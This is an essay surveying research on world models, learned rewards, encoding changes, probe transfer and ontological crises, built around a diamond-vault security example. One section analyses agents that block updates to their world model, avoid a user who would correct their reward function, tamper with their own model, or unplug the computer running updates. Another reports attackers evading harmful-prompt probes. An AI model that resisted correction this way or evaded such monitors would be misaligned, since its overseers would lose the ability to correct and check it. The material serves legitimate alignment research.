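An observer who sets an agent's goals doesn't have to infer its preferences. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that the behaviour of an agent able to pursue many goals determines an approximate model of its environment. Planning derives behaviour from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and a model, and their procedure infers the model from behaviour and goals.

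The procedure gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot's key opens a stiff lock with probability 0.7, and an observer wants to recover that number from the robot's choices. She tells it to either press a red button and then open the lock at most k times in ten attempts, or press a blue button and then open it more than k times. When k is 6, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35, so a competent robot presses blue. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven successes is 0.62, so it presses red. The observer can infer from the switch between 6 and 7 that the probability is roughly 0.7.

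In the general result, n is the largest number of successive sub-goals in the goals the agent can handle. The agent's chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.105 for 51 sub-goals and 0.053 for 201. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models on average, even though their agents failed completely at some goals. They also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

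The theorem doesn't solve Savage's problem, and Richens and colleagues don't claim it does. Savage's method fits beliefs and utilities to an agent's choices, whether or not the beliefs are true. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds, which lets them recover the environment's actual dynamics. A variant assumes instead that the agent acts consistently with its own model, and recovers that model even if it is wrong. Both versions rely on the agent adopting the goals it is given, so a robot that secretly liked blue buttons would give misleading answers.

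The original theorem also applies only when the agent observes the environment's full state, so there are no latents to recover. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to partially observable environments and to agents that choose at random. For random choices, the proof requires δ to be below one half, and the estimates are less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required. But as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the agent may not plan with the world model that an observer can extract from its behaviour. The observer also has to describe the goals in terms of states she has chosen herself.

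### How errors in a world model affect learned rewards

AI developers often assume a world model and use people's choices to learn a reward function. Typically, people compare pairs of trajectories (records of what an agent observed and did), and the developers look for a reward function that would explain the comparisons. If the world model is wrong, the learned reward function may be wrong in a way that compensates for the error.

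Suppose a person values the diamond being inside at 10 and its being gone at 0. She compares two recordings of the vault. Under the correct model, the probability that the diamond is inside is 0.9 given the first recording and 0.5 given the second, so she values the first 4 more than the second. The learner's faulty model gives 0.9 and 0.7. To explain a difference of 4 in value with a difference of only 0.2 in probability, the learner has to conclude that she values the diamond being inside at 20. More comparisons of these recordings would make the learner more certain of this wrong value.

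Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse how far such errors can spread. Their learner estimates how hidden states change and produce observations, uses Bayes's rule to infer a belief state at each step, and then fits a reward function to the comparisons. A small error in the model enters every update, and updating can magnify it. They prove that the expected error in the belief state stays bounded if the influence of earlier states fades quickly enough, given how much the observations from different states overlap. A number α summarises these two properties. If α is 0.5, for example, the bound on the accumulated error is at most twice the bound on the error from a single step.

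Zolnouri and Cayci's bound on the error in the learned reward function has three parts. The first comes from having a limited number of comparisons, and halves when that number quadruples. The second comes from errors in the belief states. The third comes from regularisation, which keeps the estimate stable when the comparisons contain too little information. More comparisons directly reduce only the first part. With the settings they choose, the other two shrink roughly with the square root of the belief error, so cutting that error to a quarter would roughly halve them.

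This is an upper bound, so the actual error may be smaller. Zolnouri and Cayci also assume that people's comparisons follow the rewards computed from correct beliefs. If a picture taped over the lens fooled the person comparing the recordings, the learner could have a perfect model of the vault and still draw the wrong conclusion about what she values.

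## When value depends on how a belief is encoded

A utility function defined over a world model's latent variables can give wrong values even when the model is perfectly accurate, because the same belief can be encoded in different ways. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model writes 90% confidence as (0.9, 0.1) and another writes it as (0.1, 0.9), so a utility function designed for one encoding can give the wrong value when applied to the other.

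Suppose the security system's reward function multiplies the first number by 10. The reward is 9 with one model and 1 with the other. The consequences are worse when the system plans. With the reversed encoding, a plan that would leave it 99% sure that the diamond is safe scores 0.1, and a plan that would leave it 99% sure that the diamond is gone scores 9.9. The system will therefore try to lose the diamond, although the vault, the evidence and its confidence are unchanged.

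### Keeping the score the same

Let z be a belief state in the old encoding and z′ = φ(z) the same belief state in the new one. The map φ is invertible, so no information is lost. A utility function U keeps its meaning only if its replacement U′ satisfies

U′(z′) = U(φ⁻¹(z′))

In other words, the new function has to convert the vector back to the old encoding before scoring it.

The rest of the world model needs the same adjustment. A decoder that reconstructs images from z must first apply φ⁻¹. A dynamics predictor f(z, a), which maps a latent and an action to the next latent, becomes φ(f(φ⁻¹(z′), a)). With these changes every prediction stays the same, so φ is a reparameterization. Training adjusts the decoder automatically, because it penalises the bad images that a mismatched decoder produces. It does not correct a utility function that someone wrote once and left alone.

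The condition is simplest when utility is a weighted sum of latents, U(z) = wᵀz, and the new encoding is linear, z′ = Az. The new weights w′ must give the same total as the old ones for every z:

w′ᵀAz = wᵀz

This requires Aᵀw′ = w, and therefore

w′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w

The new weights are the old weights multiplied by the inverse transpose of A. The inverse is there because a latent that doubles in size needs half the weight. The transpose matters when the new encoding mixes latents.

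Suppose the system's first latent is the number of diamonds in the vault and its second is the light level. The owner cares only about diamonds, so w = (10, 0). After an update, the first latent is the sum of the old two, and the second is still the light level. The rows of A are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the rows of its inverse transpose are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), so w′ = (10, −10).

| Situation | Old latents | New latents | Score with new weights | Score with old weights |
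|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond inside, dim light | (1, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 10 | 15 |
| Diamond gone, bright light | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | 0 | 20 |

If nobody revises the weights, the system will exchange the diamond for a brighter lamp. The correct weights are also easy to misread. An inspector who saw the −10 without knowing the encoding might conclude that the owner dislikes light.

A nonlinear encoding can change the form of the utility function as well as its weights. Another model might store the logarithm of the odds that the diamond is inside, which is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99. Expected utility is linear in probability, so it can't be linear in this number. A function that multiplied the log-odds by a constant would value the step from 0.9 to 0.99 more than the step from 0.5 to 0.9, which is actually worth more than four times as much. An engineer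 who restricts the utility function to weighted sums therefore can't always adapt it to a new encoding by choosing new weights.

The inverse transpose also appears in the theory of language models. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) study models that represent a text as one vector and each possible next token as another, and compute the token's probability from the product of the two. Suppose two such models have vectors of the same length and make identical predictions. If one model's vectors vary in enough directions, a matrix M converts one model's text vectors into the other's, and the inverse transpose of M does the same for the token vectors, measured relative to a reference token. The token vectors must follow this rule because they produce the predictions, whereas a utility function's weights don't, so they follow it only if someone applies it.

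Marconato and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, a given property can be read out linearly from either all models with the same predictions or none of them. So if a designer moves a linear utility function from one such model to another, some set of weights will work in the new one. But the result covers only the parts of the vectors that affect predictions. The other parts can differ arbitrarily between models, so a utility function that depended on them might have no counterpart in the new model.

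### Why prediction doesn't settle the encoding

Better prediction won't necessarily return a model to its old encoding. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) therefore defines success as recovering the world's latents "up to" some class of transformations. If the class contains only the identity, the network has recovered the latents themselves. But the paper cites earlier work showing that observations alone don't identify the latents when observations can depend on latents in sufficiently flexible nonlinear ways.

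Further assumptions narrow the possibilities. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) analyses a method that trains a network to give similar vectors to related observations, such as successive video frames, while keeping the vectors in a standard Gaussian distribution. The paper assumes that the world's true latents are independent and Gaussian. If successive values of each latent have a correlation of 0.9, a linear function of the latents keeps that correlation, while a purely quadratic one has a correlation of only 0.81. Nonlinear distortion therefore makes the training score worse, and the best possible network recovers the true latents up to a rotation or reflection.

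The Gaussian assumption matters in practice. Klindt and colleagues trained networks on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, a linear function of the true angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the learned vectors. When the angles came from the movements of a trained controller, a linear function never explained more than half, so even the correct rotation wouldn't be enough to transfer a utility function.

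A rotation remains possible even for a model that predicts the effects of actions, as Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, prove. Suppose the next state is Dz + Ba + ξ, where D and B are matrices, a is the action and ξ is noise that nobody can predict. Let Q be any rotation or reflection, and let the network encode each state as y = Qz. It can then predict the next vector as

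QDQᵀy + QBa = Q(Dz + Ba)

because QᵀQ is the identity. The actual next vector is Q(Dz + Ba + ξ), so the error is Qξ, which is exactly as long as ξ. For example, if Q swaps the two latents, an error of (0.3, 0.4) becomes (0.4, 0.3). The squared length is 0.25 in both cases, so the loss gives training no reason to prefer either encoding.

The distribution of the latents doesn't help either, because the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on distance from the centre, which rotation doesn't change. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) instead use the set of observed variables that each latent affects. If two latents affect different pixels, mixing them produces variables that each affect both sets of pixels. Their method searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies between latents and observed variables. They prove that this recovers each latent separately if no two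 latents affect exactly the same observed variables and the effects don't happen to cancel.

This still leaves the order and signs of the latents undetermined. With two latents there are eight possibilities, one of which is the swap between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). With ten latents there are more than 3.7 billion. This ambiguity is easier to resolve than a rotation, because an engineer could compare two moments that differ only in whether the diamond was inside, and see which latent changed and in which direction. But she would have to know where the diamond was, and the training objective doesn't supply that information.

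Another option is a utility function that no rotation affects. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in the rotated latents gives the same plan and the same value as planning in the true ones, provided that rotating the state never changes its cost. Rotation also preserves distances between encoded states, which is one attraction of defining goals as distances. However, if a cost depends on a single state and rotation never changes it, it can depend only on the length of the state's vector. If the diamond latent is 1 when the diamond is inside and −1 when it is gone, and all the other latents are 0, both vectors have length 1, so the utility would be the same whether or not the diamond had been stolen.

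A related problem arises when reading a preference directly from a trained network's internal activity. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a language model's internal vectors to change its output, for instance to make it more polite. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that multiplying the internal vectors by an invertible matrix, and adjusting the later weights to compensate, leaves the outputs unchanged. Different directions can also have similar effects within one network. Two methods for finding a sentiment direction in Llama-3.1-8B produced vectors about 123 degrees apart, yet the difference between their effects on the output fell below the usual threshold for a small effect. This would be less surprising if neither vector changed the output much, since any two weak interventions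 have similar effects. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a direction is the model's concept of something just because adding it has the expected effect.

### An agent that can foresee the change

So far, the agent has done nothing about the change in encoding. A capable agent might predict the change, and Everitt and colleagues analyse what it would then have reason to do.

In their diagram, the state of the environment affects the observation. The observation, the previous belief and action, and the world model together determine the new belief state. The belief state and the reward function determine the reward. Actions can also affect later versions of the world model and the reward function, so each belief needs two labels, one for when the observation arrives and one for the version of the model that interprets it.

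An agent could benefit from changing its model and reward function if it scored the future with whichever ones it would have by then. It might install a model that always outputs (1, 0), for a permanent score of 10. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls this kind of agent hedonistic. Such tampering could also undermine proposals to limit an AI's side effects. In *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel review a proposal in which the agent estimates billions of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and receives a penalty if its actions change them. Naiff and Goel note that when the estimates come from the agent's own world model, the proposal depends on the assumption that the agent doesn't tamper with that model.

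Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive by having the agent evaluate every imagined future with its present reward function and world model. The agent then gains nothing in itself from corrupting its later model, because it evaluates the outcome with its present one. But it will choose later actions with the reward function and model it has at that time. If these differ from its present ones, the agent may undo its own earlier work, a problem called time-inconsistency.

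Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. A time-inconsistency-considering (TI-considering) agent plans on the basis that its later model and reward function will determine its later actions. Its diagram contains a path from the present action through the later world model, the later action and the later state of the vault to today's evaluation of that state. The agent may therefore want to preserve its present world model, or to have its reward function updated along with the model. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present model and reward function would determine all its future actions. In the diagram it uses for planning, the later model has no path to utility, so the agent has no reason to influence that model.

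Suppose engineers plan to install a better world model tonight that reverses the encoding. The new model would keep the diamond safe with probability 0.97 if the reward function matched it, but with probability 0.05 if the old reward function stayed in place, because the system would then work against its owner. The present model and reward function would keep the diamond safe with probability 0.95. A safe diamond is worth 10, blocking the update subtracts 1 because it annoys the owner, and having the reward function rewritten to match subtracts 0.5.

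| Choice | Value if the agent considers the change | Value if the agent ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the new model alone | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Block the new model | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Allow it and update the reward function | 9.2 | 9.0 |

The TI-considering agent prefers the matched update and blocks the new model if that update isn't available. The TI-ignoring agent accepts the new model without the repair, expecting 9.5 but getting 0.5.

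Everitt and colleagues illustrate the opposite risk with a grid in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. Its reward function mistakenly favours rocks, but visiting the user will correct it to favour diamonds. An optimal TI-considering agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, while a TI-ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. But the TI-ignoring agent would also walk over tiles that scramble its reward function if they lay on its shortest route. The 2016 paper on self-modification also finds that such agents are indifferent to modification and may damage themselves. Designers choosing between the two have to decide whether accidental changes to the reward function or mistaken goals are the greater danger.

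Both designs also have practical drawbacks. A TI-considering agent has to plan backwards from the last step, working out what each possible version of itself would do. A TI-ignoring agent is simpler, because it rolls its present model forward and adds up the rewards. But it optimises for a future that won't happen, which may restrict how engineers can train it.

Everitt and colleagues note that an agent can consider changes to some parts of itself while ignoring changes to others. This compromise is risky when the parts have to match, as they do in the vault example. An agent that considers changes to its world model but ignores changes to its reward function will expect even the matched update to fail, because it imagines the new model paired with the old reward function. It will therefore value that option at 0 and block the update. An agent that considers only changes to its reward function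 will accept the new model but refuse the repair, because the new reward function looks disastrous when paired with the old encoding.

### The assumptions behind the analysis

Everitt and colleagues make three assumptions about the reward function, and the analysis of beliefs needs the first of them for the world model too:

- It is private, so it affects the environment only through the agent's actions. If an insurer could read the system's confidence and lower the premium when it was high, the system would have another reason to alter its model. Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.
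- Changes to it carry no information about how the environment will behave. Otherwise, a TI-considering agent might make a change just to learn from the user's reaction. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as if it will never observe later reward functions.
- The reward for a situation depends on the situation, and not on which reward function the agent has at the time.

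Under these assumptions, the only reason a TI-considering agent has to influence its reward function is to preserve it. That conclusion doesn't fully apply to world models. Engineers usually update a world model because they have learned something, so changes to it often carry information about the environment. A TI-considering agent might well favor a more accurate model, as the security system does in the table, provided its reward function still works with it.

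Under Hibbard's assumptions, an agent that will not rewrite its utility function will not choose to modify its prediction model either. He treats updating that model as part of the agent's definition rather than an action it selects, so the agent can learn even if its utility function gives it no reason to. This is less reassuring if the agent can reach the computer that runs the updates, because it could then stop them through an ordinary action, such as unplugging the computer.

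### Whether protecting a belief makes it a preference

Belief and preference remain separate, in the causal sense, when the TI-considering system blocks an update to its world model. The system values only the diamond, and it blocks the update for the diamond's sake, though this can look like a preference about its own beliefs. Its later model affects utility only by determining its later actions, and beliefs influence actions in any agent that plans. Similarly, a driver who wants to get home safely may refuse a drink because it would impair her judgement, without valuing sobriety for its own sake.

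The wish to block the update does reveal a failure of architectural separability. The owner can't replace the world model without changing what the utility function means, and the agent has recognized this. If the reward function automatically applied φ⁻¹ to each new encoding, this reason for resistance would disappear. An experimenter could therefore offer the agent a reparameterized model with a correctly matched reward function, without requiring it to give anything up. An agent that resists only because of the mismatch should not object. If an agent understands and trusts the offer but still gives up something else it values to keep the old encoding, it values something about the encoding itself.

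The test works only for changes of encoding, because the agent will use its present beliefs to judge a new model that makes different predictions. Suppose an update would lower the agent's probability that the diamond is inside from 0.9 to 0.5 without any new evidence. The agent is in the same position as the vault's owner when an AI starts from different assumptions. It would accept a loss of up to 1.3 to prevent the update, even if its utility function could read every encoding perfectly.

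Separability therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will accept correction. If an owner solves the encoding problem, she can install a new model without corrupting the system's goals, but the system may still resist if it considers the new model's beliefs false. She might then prefer a TI-ignoring design, but she would have to check for herself that the model and reward function match, because the system would have no reason to do so.

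## Keeping a utility function intact when the world model is retrained

An owner who retrains her security system's world model could keep the utility function intact if she knew φ, the map from the old encoding to the new one. But training doesn't produce φ, and φ may not exist, because training can also change what a network represents. In practice she has a reward head fitted to the old network's vectors, a new network, and whatever examples she has kept.

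### Re-encoding, drift and lost distinctions

Suppose the old head gives 10 to a recording of the real diamond, and 0 to a recording of a glass copy or an empty pedestal. Retraining may only re-encode the vectors, so that the new network still distinguishes all three situations but represents them with different numbers. It may also shift the vectors gradually, so that the old head becomes slightly less accurate over time. Or the new network may represent the diamond and the copy with the same vector, because they look alike on camera and its training didn't require distinguishing them, in which case no head can restore the old scores.

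The owner can use labelled recordings to find out which has happened. She runs them through the new network and tries the old head on the new vectors, a new head trained on those vectors, and the old head after a fitted map has converted the new vectors to the old representation.

| What happened | Old head, unchanged | New head | Old head with a good map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding | May fail completely | Works as before | Works as before |
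| Gradual drift | Worsens from checkpoint to checkpoint | Works as before | Works as before |
| Diamond and copy merged | Fails on copies | Fails on copies | Fails on copies |

She has to check the copies separately. If one recording in 500 shows a copy, a head that mistakes every copy for the diamond but gets everything else right is still 99.8% accurate. If a new head fails, the network may still represent the distinction, because a linear head can miss information stored in a nonlinear form. She should try a more flexible head before concluding that the distinction is gone.

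To track drift during training, a researcher can score the same recordings at every checkpoint and compare the rankings. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) does this for an agent that infers its reward from observed behaviour, and finds that the reward changes quickly at first and then settles. Some of that change was intended, since the agent was still learning what to value. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) applies a frozen probe to fine-tuned versions of a language model, and keeps only probes that were accurate on the original. This is sensible, because a poor probe could fail on the new model even without drift.

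### Old probes on new models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared old and new probes. He trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base language models, using 450 prompts whose safe examples deliberately contain alarming words. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to a chat model and a reasoning model trained from the same base. The reasoning models were distilled, which here means they were trained further on text written by a stronger model.

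The numbers below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Base model | Old probe, base model | Old probe, distilled model | New probe, distilled model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
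| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The last column shows the angle between the old and new directions from the average safe prompt to the average harmful one. New probes did slightly better than old ones, so there was some drift, but the distilled models kept all the information the probes needed. The chat models gave similar results. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated about as much.

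An old linear probe still keeps most of the separation between the two groups of prompts after a 35° rotation. A probe measures only the component of a vector along its own direction. If the groups formed round clouds of equal spread, an old probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation after a rotation of θ, or 82% at 35°. The old probes actually kept 88% to 98%, probably because some of the rotation was in directions they don't measure.

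The ranking of prompts survived better than the scores. On a separate set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, probes using the same threshold wrongly flagged 29% to 42% in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't detect this kind of change and is a poor measure for a utility function, whose exact values also affect choices.

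### Five ways to repair the score

The owner could avoid the problem by freezing the encoder. In the world models studied in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma et al., 2026), a fixed vision network encodes each image, and training changes only a predictor that forecasts the next vectors. A head that reads the encoder's vectors can therefore stay as it is. Training can still disrupt a head that reads the predictor's internal vectors, and in several environments these became less like the encoder's vectors as training went on. Freezing also assumes that the encoder already captures everything the utility function will ever need, since a frozen encoder that can't distinguish diamond from glass can't learn to do so.

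Her second option is to retrain the head. She needs to have stored the original recordings, because the old vectors are in the wrong encoding. She then runs the recordings through the new network and fits a new head to the old labels. This assumes that the labels are right and cover the cases that matter. Coverage is a serious limitation. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) found that the average error of supervised reward models rose by 138% on tasks outside their training.

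If she has recordings but no labels, she can run each recording through both networks, find the map M that best predicts the old vector from the new one, and apply the old head to the result. For a linear head with weights w, this is the same as using the weights Mᵀw on the new vectors. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that a steering vector has to go through a map from old to new instead. The rules for head weights and steering vectors agree only if the map is a rotation.

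*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) tested this remedy on six language models from four families. They ran 600 neutral sentences through each pair of models, fitted a rotation between the resulting vectors, and used it to move probes from each model to every other, which gave 30 transfers. In the first 12, the moved probes for harmful requests reached an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for probes trained on the target model. For probes that detect whether a statement is true, the figures were 0.82 and 0.87. The other 18 transfers gave similar results. But a moved probe for harmful requests was only about as good as one trained on four labelled examples from the target model, and a moved probe for maths problems was about as good as one trained on 57. An owner with a few dozen good labels may therefore do better to train a new probe.

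The remedy worked much less well for sycophancy, where the probe had to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. The AUC of one type of probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62, partly because the models changed their answers in different cases, so the correct labels differed between them. A head that scores facts about the vault avoids this problem, but a head that scores the system's own future behaviour might not.

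A fourth remedy is to describe each vector by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples. Moschella and colleagues introduced these "relative representations" in 2022. The owner might choose a picture of the diamond, a picture of an empty pedestal and a few hundred others, and train the head on the cosines between each new recording's vector and the reference vectors. When the network changes, she runs the references through it again. Rotating the vectors or multiplying them all by the same number leaves every cosine unchanged.

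Other changes of encoding don't preserve cosines. In the earlier example where one latent became the sum of diamonds and light, the cosine between "diamond inside, dim light" and "diamond gone, bright light" rises from 0.45 to 0.89. Alpman and Altun also found that relative representations did worse than a fitted rotation, even when they used every layer of the network. With thresholds set to flag 5% of safe prompts, the best multi-layer version caught 41% of harmful prompts, while the rotation caught 81%.

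The last remedy is to alternate between updating the network and updating its value function. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) trains a language model to reason in internal vectors, while a value head estimates the reward each step will lead to. The head stays frozen while the model changes, then is trained on the new vectors. This keeps the head current but requires a reliable source of reward in every round. If the vault's owner supplied labels only at the start, and later rounds used the head's own scores as labels, the network and the head could drift together with no independent labels to correct them.

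### Why a map that fits well can fail on rare cases

Suppose the old network has one variable for whether there is an object on the pedestal and another for whether that object is glass, and the head computes 10 × object − 10 × glass. Suppose also that the new network represents both variables exactly as before, so the correct map leaves them unchanged.

The owner doesn't know this. She fits a map to 1,000 recordings, of which 600 show the diamond, 398 an empty pedestal and two a glass copy. She uses ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. With a penalty coefficient of 10 and no constant term, combining the head with the map gives weights of about 9.8 and −1.6.

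| Recording | Old score | Score through the map |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 10 | 9.8 |
| Empty pedestal | 0 | 0 |
| Glass copy | 0 | 8.2 |

The mapped scores explain more than 99% of the variation in the old ones, but a copy now scores nearly as high as the diamond. This is because the penalty shrinks the directions in which the recordings vary least, and the glass variable hardly varies in them. A rotation can't shrink any direction, and the rotation that best fits these recordings gives the copy its correct score of 0. But if the recordings had included no copies, the data wouldn't have determined the sign of the glass variable, and a copy could have scored 20.

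Alpman and Altun found the same effect in real networks. With 600 sentences, more flexible maps, including ridge regression and small neural networks, matched the target vectors more closely than a rotation did, but the probes they moved had a typical AUC of 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the rotation. The ranking was the same with 20,000 sentences. Ridge regression compressed the directions in which ordinary sentences vary least about seven times as much as those in which they vary most. The top quarter of directions contained 97% of the variation in the sentences, but about 40% of the weight of the probe for maths problems lay outside that quarter.

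Varying the examples helped more than adding to them. When Alpman and Altun replaced some of their 600 encyclopedia sentences with code, dialogue and text in other languages, the AUC on an unfamiliar set of malicious prompts rose from 0.78 to 0.89, higher than with 5,000 encyclopedia sentences. For the vault, this suggests that a few dozen staged recordings of glass copies would help more than another year of uneventful footage.

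An owner may not have the same recordings for both networks. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that translation is possible without them, at least for text embeddings, the vectors that search engines use to compare documents. The two sets of vectors can come from entirely different texts. Their method, vec2vec, trains translators in both directions so that translated vectors are hard to distinguish from real ones, return to their starting point when translated back, and keep their similarities to one another.

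A high average cosine between translated and true vectors doesn't guarantee that the translation can identify the right text. For one pair of models, GTR and E5, the cosine averaged 0.83 on questions and encyclopedia text like those used in training, and the true vector was the nearest of 8,192 candidates 84% of the time. On medical records the average cosine was still 0.82, but the translation found the right record only 1% of the time. Ten guesses at the diseases mentioned in a record included a correct one in 9% of cases when based on the translated vectors, compared with 97% when based on E5's own vectors. Medical records resemble one another, so a translation can be close to all of them and still miss the differences between patients. Some other pairs of models did far better, including a few that matched every record correctly.

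### Do networks converge on the same representation?

These repairs would be easier if capable networks represented the world in the same way. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that capable networks come to do this whatever data they learn from, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision network and the ten most similar captions according to a language network, then counted how many pairs were on both lists. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

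Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise with the size of a network even when there is no real similarity. Longer vectors produce more chance correlations, and searching more layers for the best match raises the highest score found by chance. They estimated the chance scores by shuffling the pairs, then counted only the similarity above them. With this correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Networks increasingly matched in which examples they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that these measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast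 isn't simply between local and global structure.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with more images and captions to choose from. The vision and language networks shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours with 1,024 candidates, but only 0.8% with 15 million. With few candidates, both networks may match one car with another because nothing closer is available. With millions, the vision network finds a car in the same pose, while the language network finds a caption about the same model of car. Two vision networks, or two language networks, still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections.

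*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) defends part of the original claim. It finds that newer language models continue the trend if the captions are clean and informative, but that agreement between vision and language networks is still well below agreement between networks of the same kind. Most retraining replaces a network with another of the same kind, so the vault's owner is usually in the better position. Networks share some structure even in harder cases. In *DuoJEPA* (2026), a single scaled rotation between separately trained networks matched X-rays with their written reports nearly 80% of the time.

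*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar structure doesn't guarantee similar meaning. One network might have a variable for the diamond, and another a variable for anything that looks like the diamond. The two networks could arrange a year of footage identically and differ only when someone brings in a copy.

A stricter test, called model stitching, checks whether one network can use another's vectors. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and train only a small adapter between them. Li and colleagues stitched together predictors from world models with different vision encoders, then had the combined models plan routes in two simulated environments. In an open maze, every combination succeeded in 72% to 90% of attempts. In a task with a wall, success rates ranged from 0% to 64%. The failures came when the early layers belonged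 to a model that was weaker at that task, which fits the idea that an adapter can translate information but can't add what the early layers failed to capture.

Successful stitching is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) notes that a stitched model may work because the adapter uses parts of the first network's vectors that have no effect on that network's own behaviour. A reward head moved this way could likewise give sensible scores for reasons largely unrelated to what the old head measured.

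### Agreement on average and the plans an agent picks

All these averages describe sampled cases, but an agent searches for the highest-scoring plan, so a rare error matters as soon as the agent can find it. If one plan in 10,000 is badly overrated, a person who tests a hundred will probably see nothing wrong. A system that considers 10,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one overrated plan, and it will choose that plan if it scores higher than every accurately rated one.

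With the ridge map above, the system can choose a wrongly scored outcome even when another outcome scores higher. Suppose the system can keep the real diamond safe with probability 0.8 at best. Through the map, that plan scores 0.8 × 9.8, or about 7.8, while swapping the diamond for a glass copy that no thief will bother to take scores 8.2. Under the original head, the two plans scored 8 and 0.

Theoretical guarantees don't remove this risk. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses the similarity between the two sets of vectors to bound a stitched network's expected error over a fixed distribution of cases, but an agent that searches for high scores changes that distribution.

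Alpman and Altun tested how a moved probe holds up against search by letting an attacker try up to 20 changes to the end of a malicious prompt to get it past the probe. The AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.95, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the moved probe caught just half of the attacks, while a probe trained on the target model caught 83%. Twenty attempts is very little search compared with what a planning agent can do. The experiment also tested a detector of malicious prompts, and a reward head might do better or worse.

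The owner can learn more by having the retrained system plan in simulation before she relies on it. She can collect the plans it scores highest, judge what happens to the diamond in each, and use the mistakes she finds as labelled cases for the next head. This only works if the simulation includes things like glass copies and she can recognise them herself. Even then, a stronger planner may find errors that a weaker one missed.

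## Translating a utility function into a new ontology

If an agent adopts a world model with different states, objects and variables, its utility function may have nothing left to apply to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an "ontological crisis". Its example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so it no longer has a defined way to score a state.

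The obvious remedy is a map φ from the new states to the old ones. If U scores old states, then U(φ(s)) scores a new state s. Where the match is uncertain, φ gives a probability distribution over old states, and the utility of the new state is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities. The same method works when only the encoding of the states has changed, because φ is then a one-to-one match, but such a match may not exist between two different ontologies.

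### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example | Utility from the translation map | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old state splits | "Diamond inside" becomes "natural diamond inside" and "synthetic diamond inside" | 10 for both | Whether the owner prefers one kind |
| Old states merge | The new model doesn't distinguish the diamond from a glass copy | An average of 10 and 0 | Which weights to use |
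| A boundary moves | "At the pedestal" used to mean within three metres, and now means within four | An average for the state that straddles the old line | Which weights to use |
| An old kind of thing disappears | The burglar behind every local theft turns out not to exist | Possibly none | What the agent should now want |

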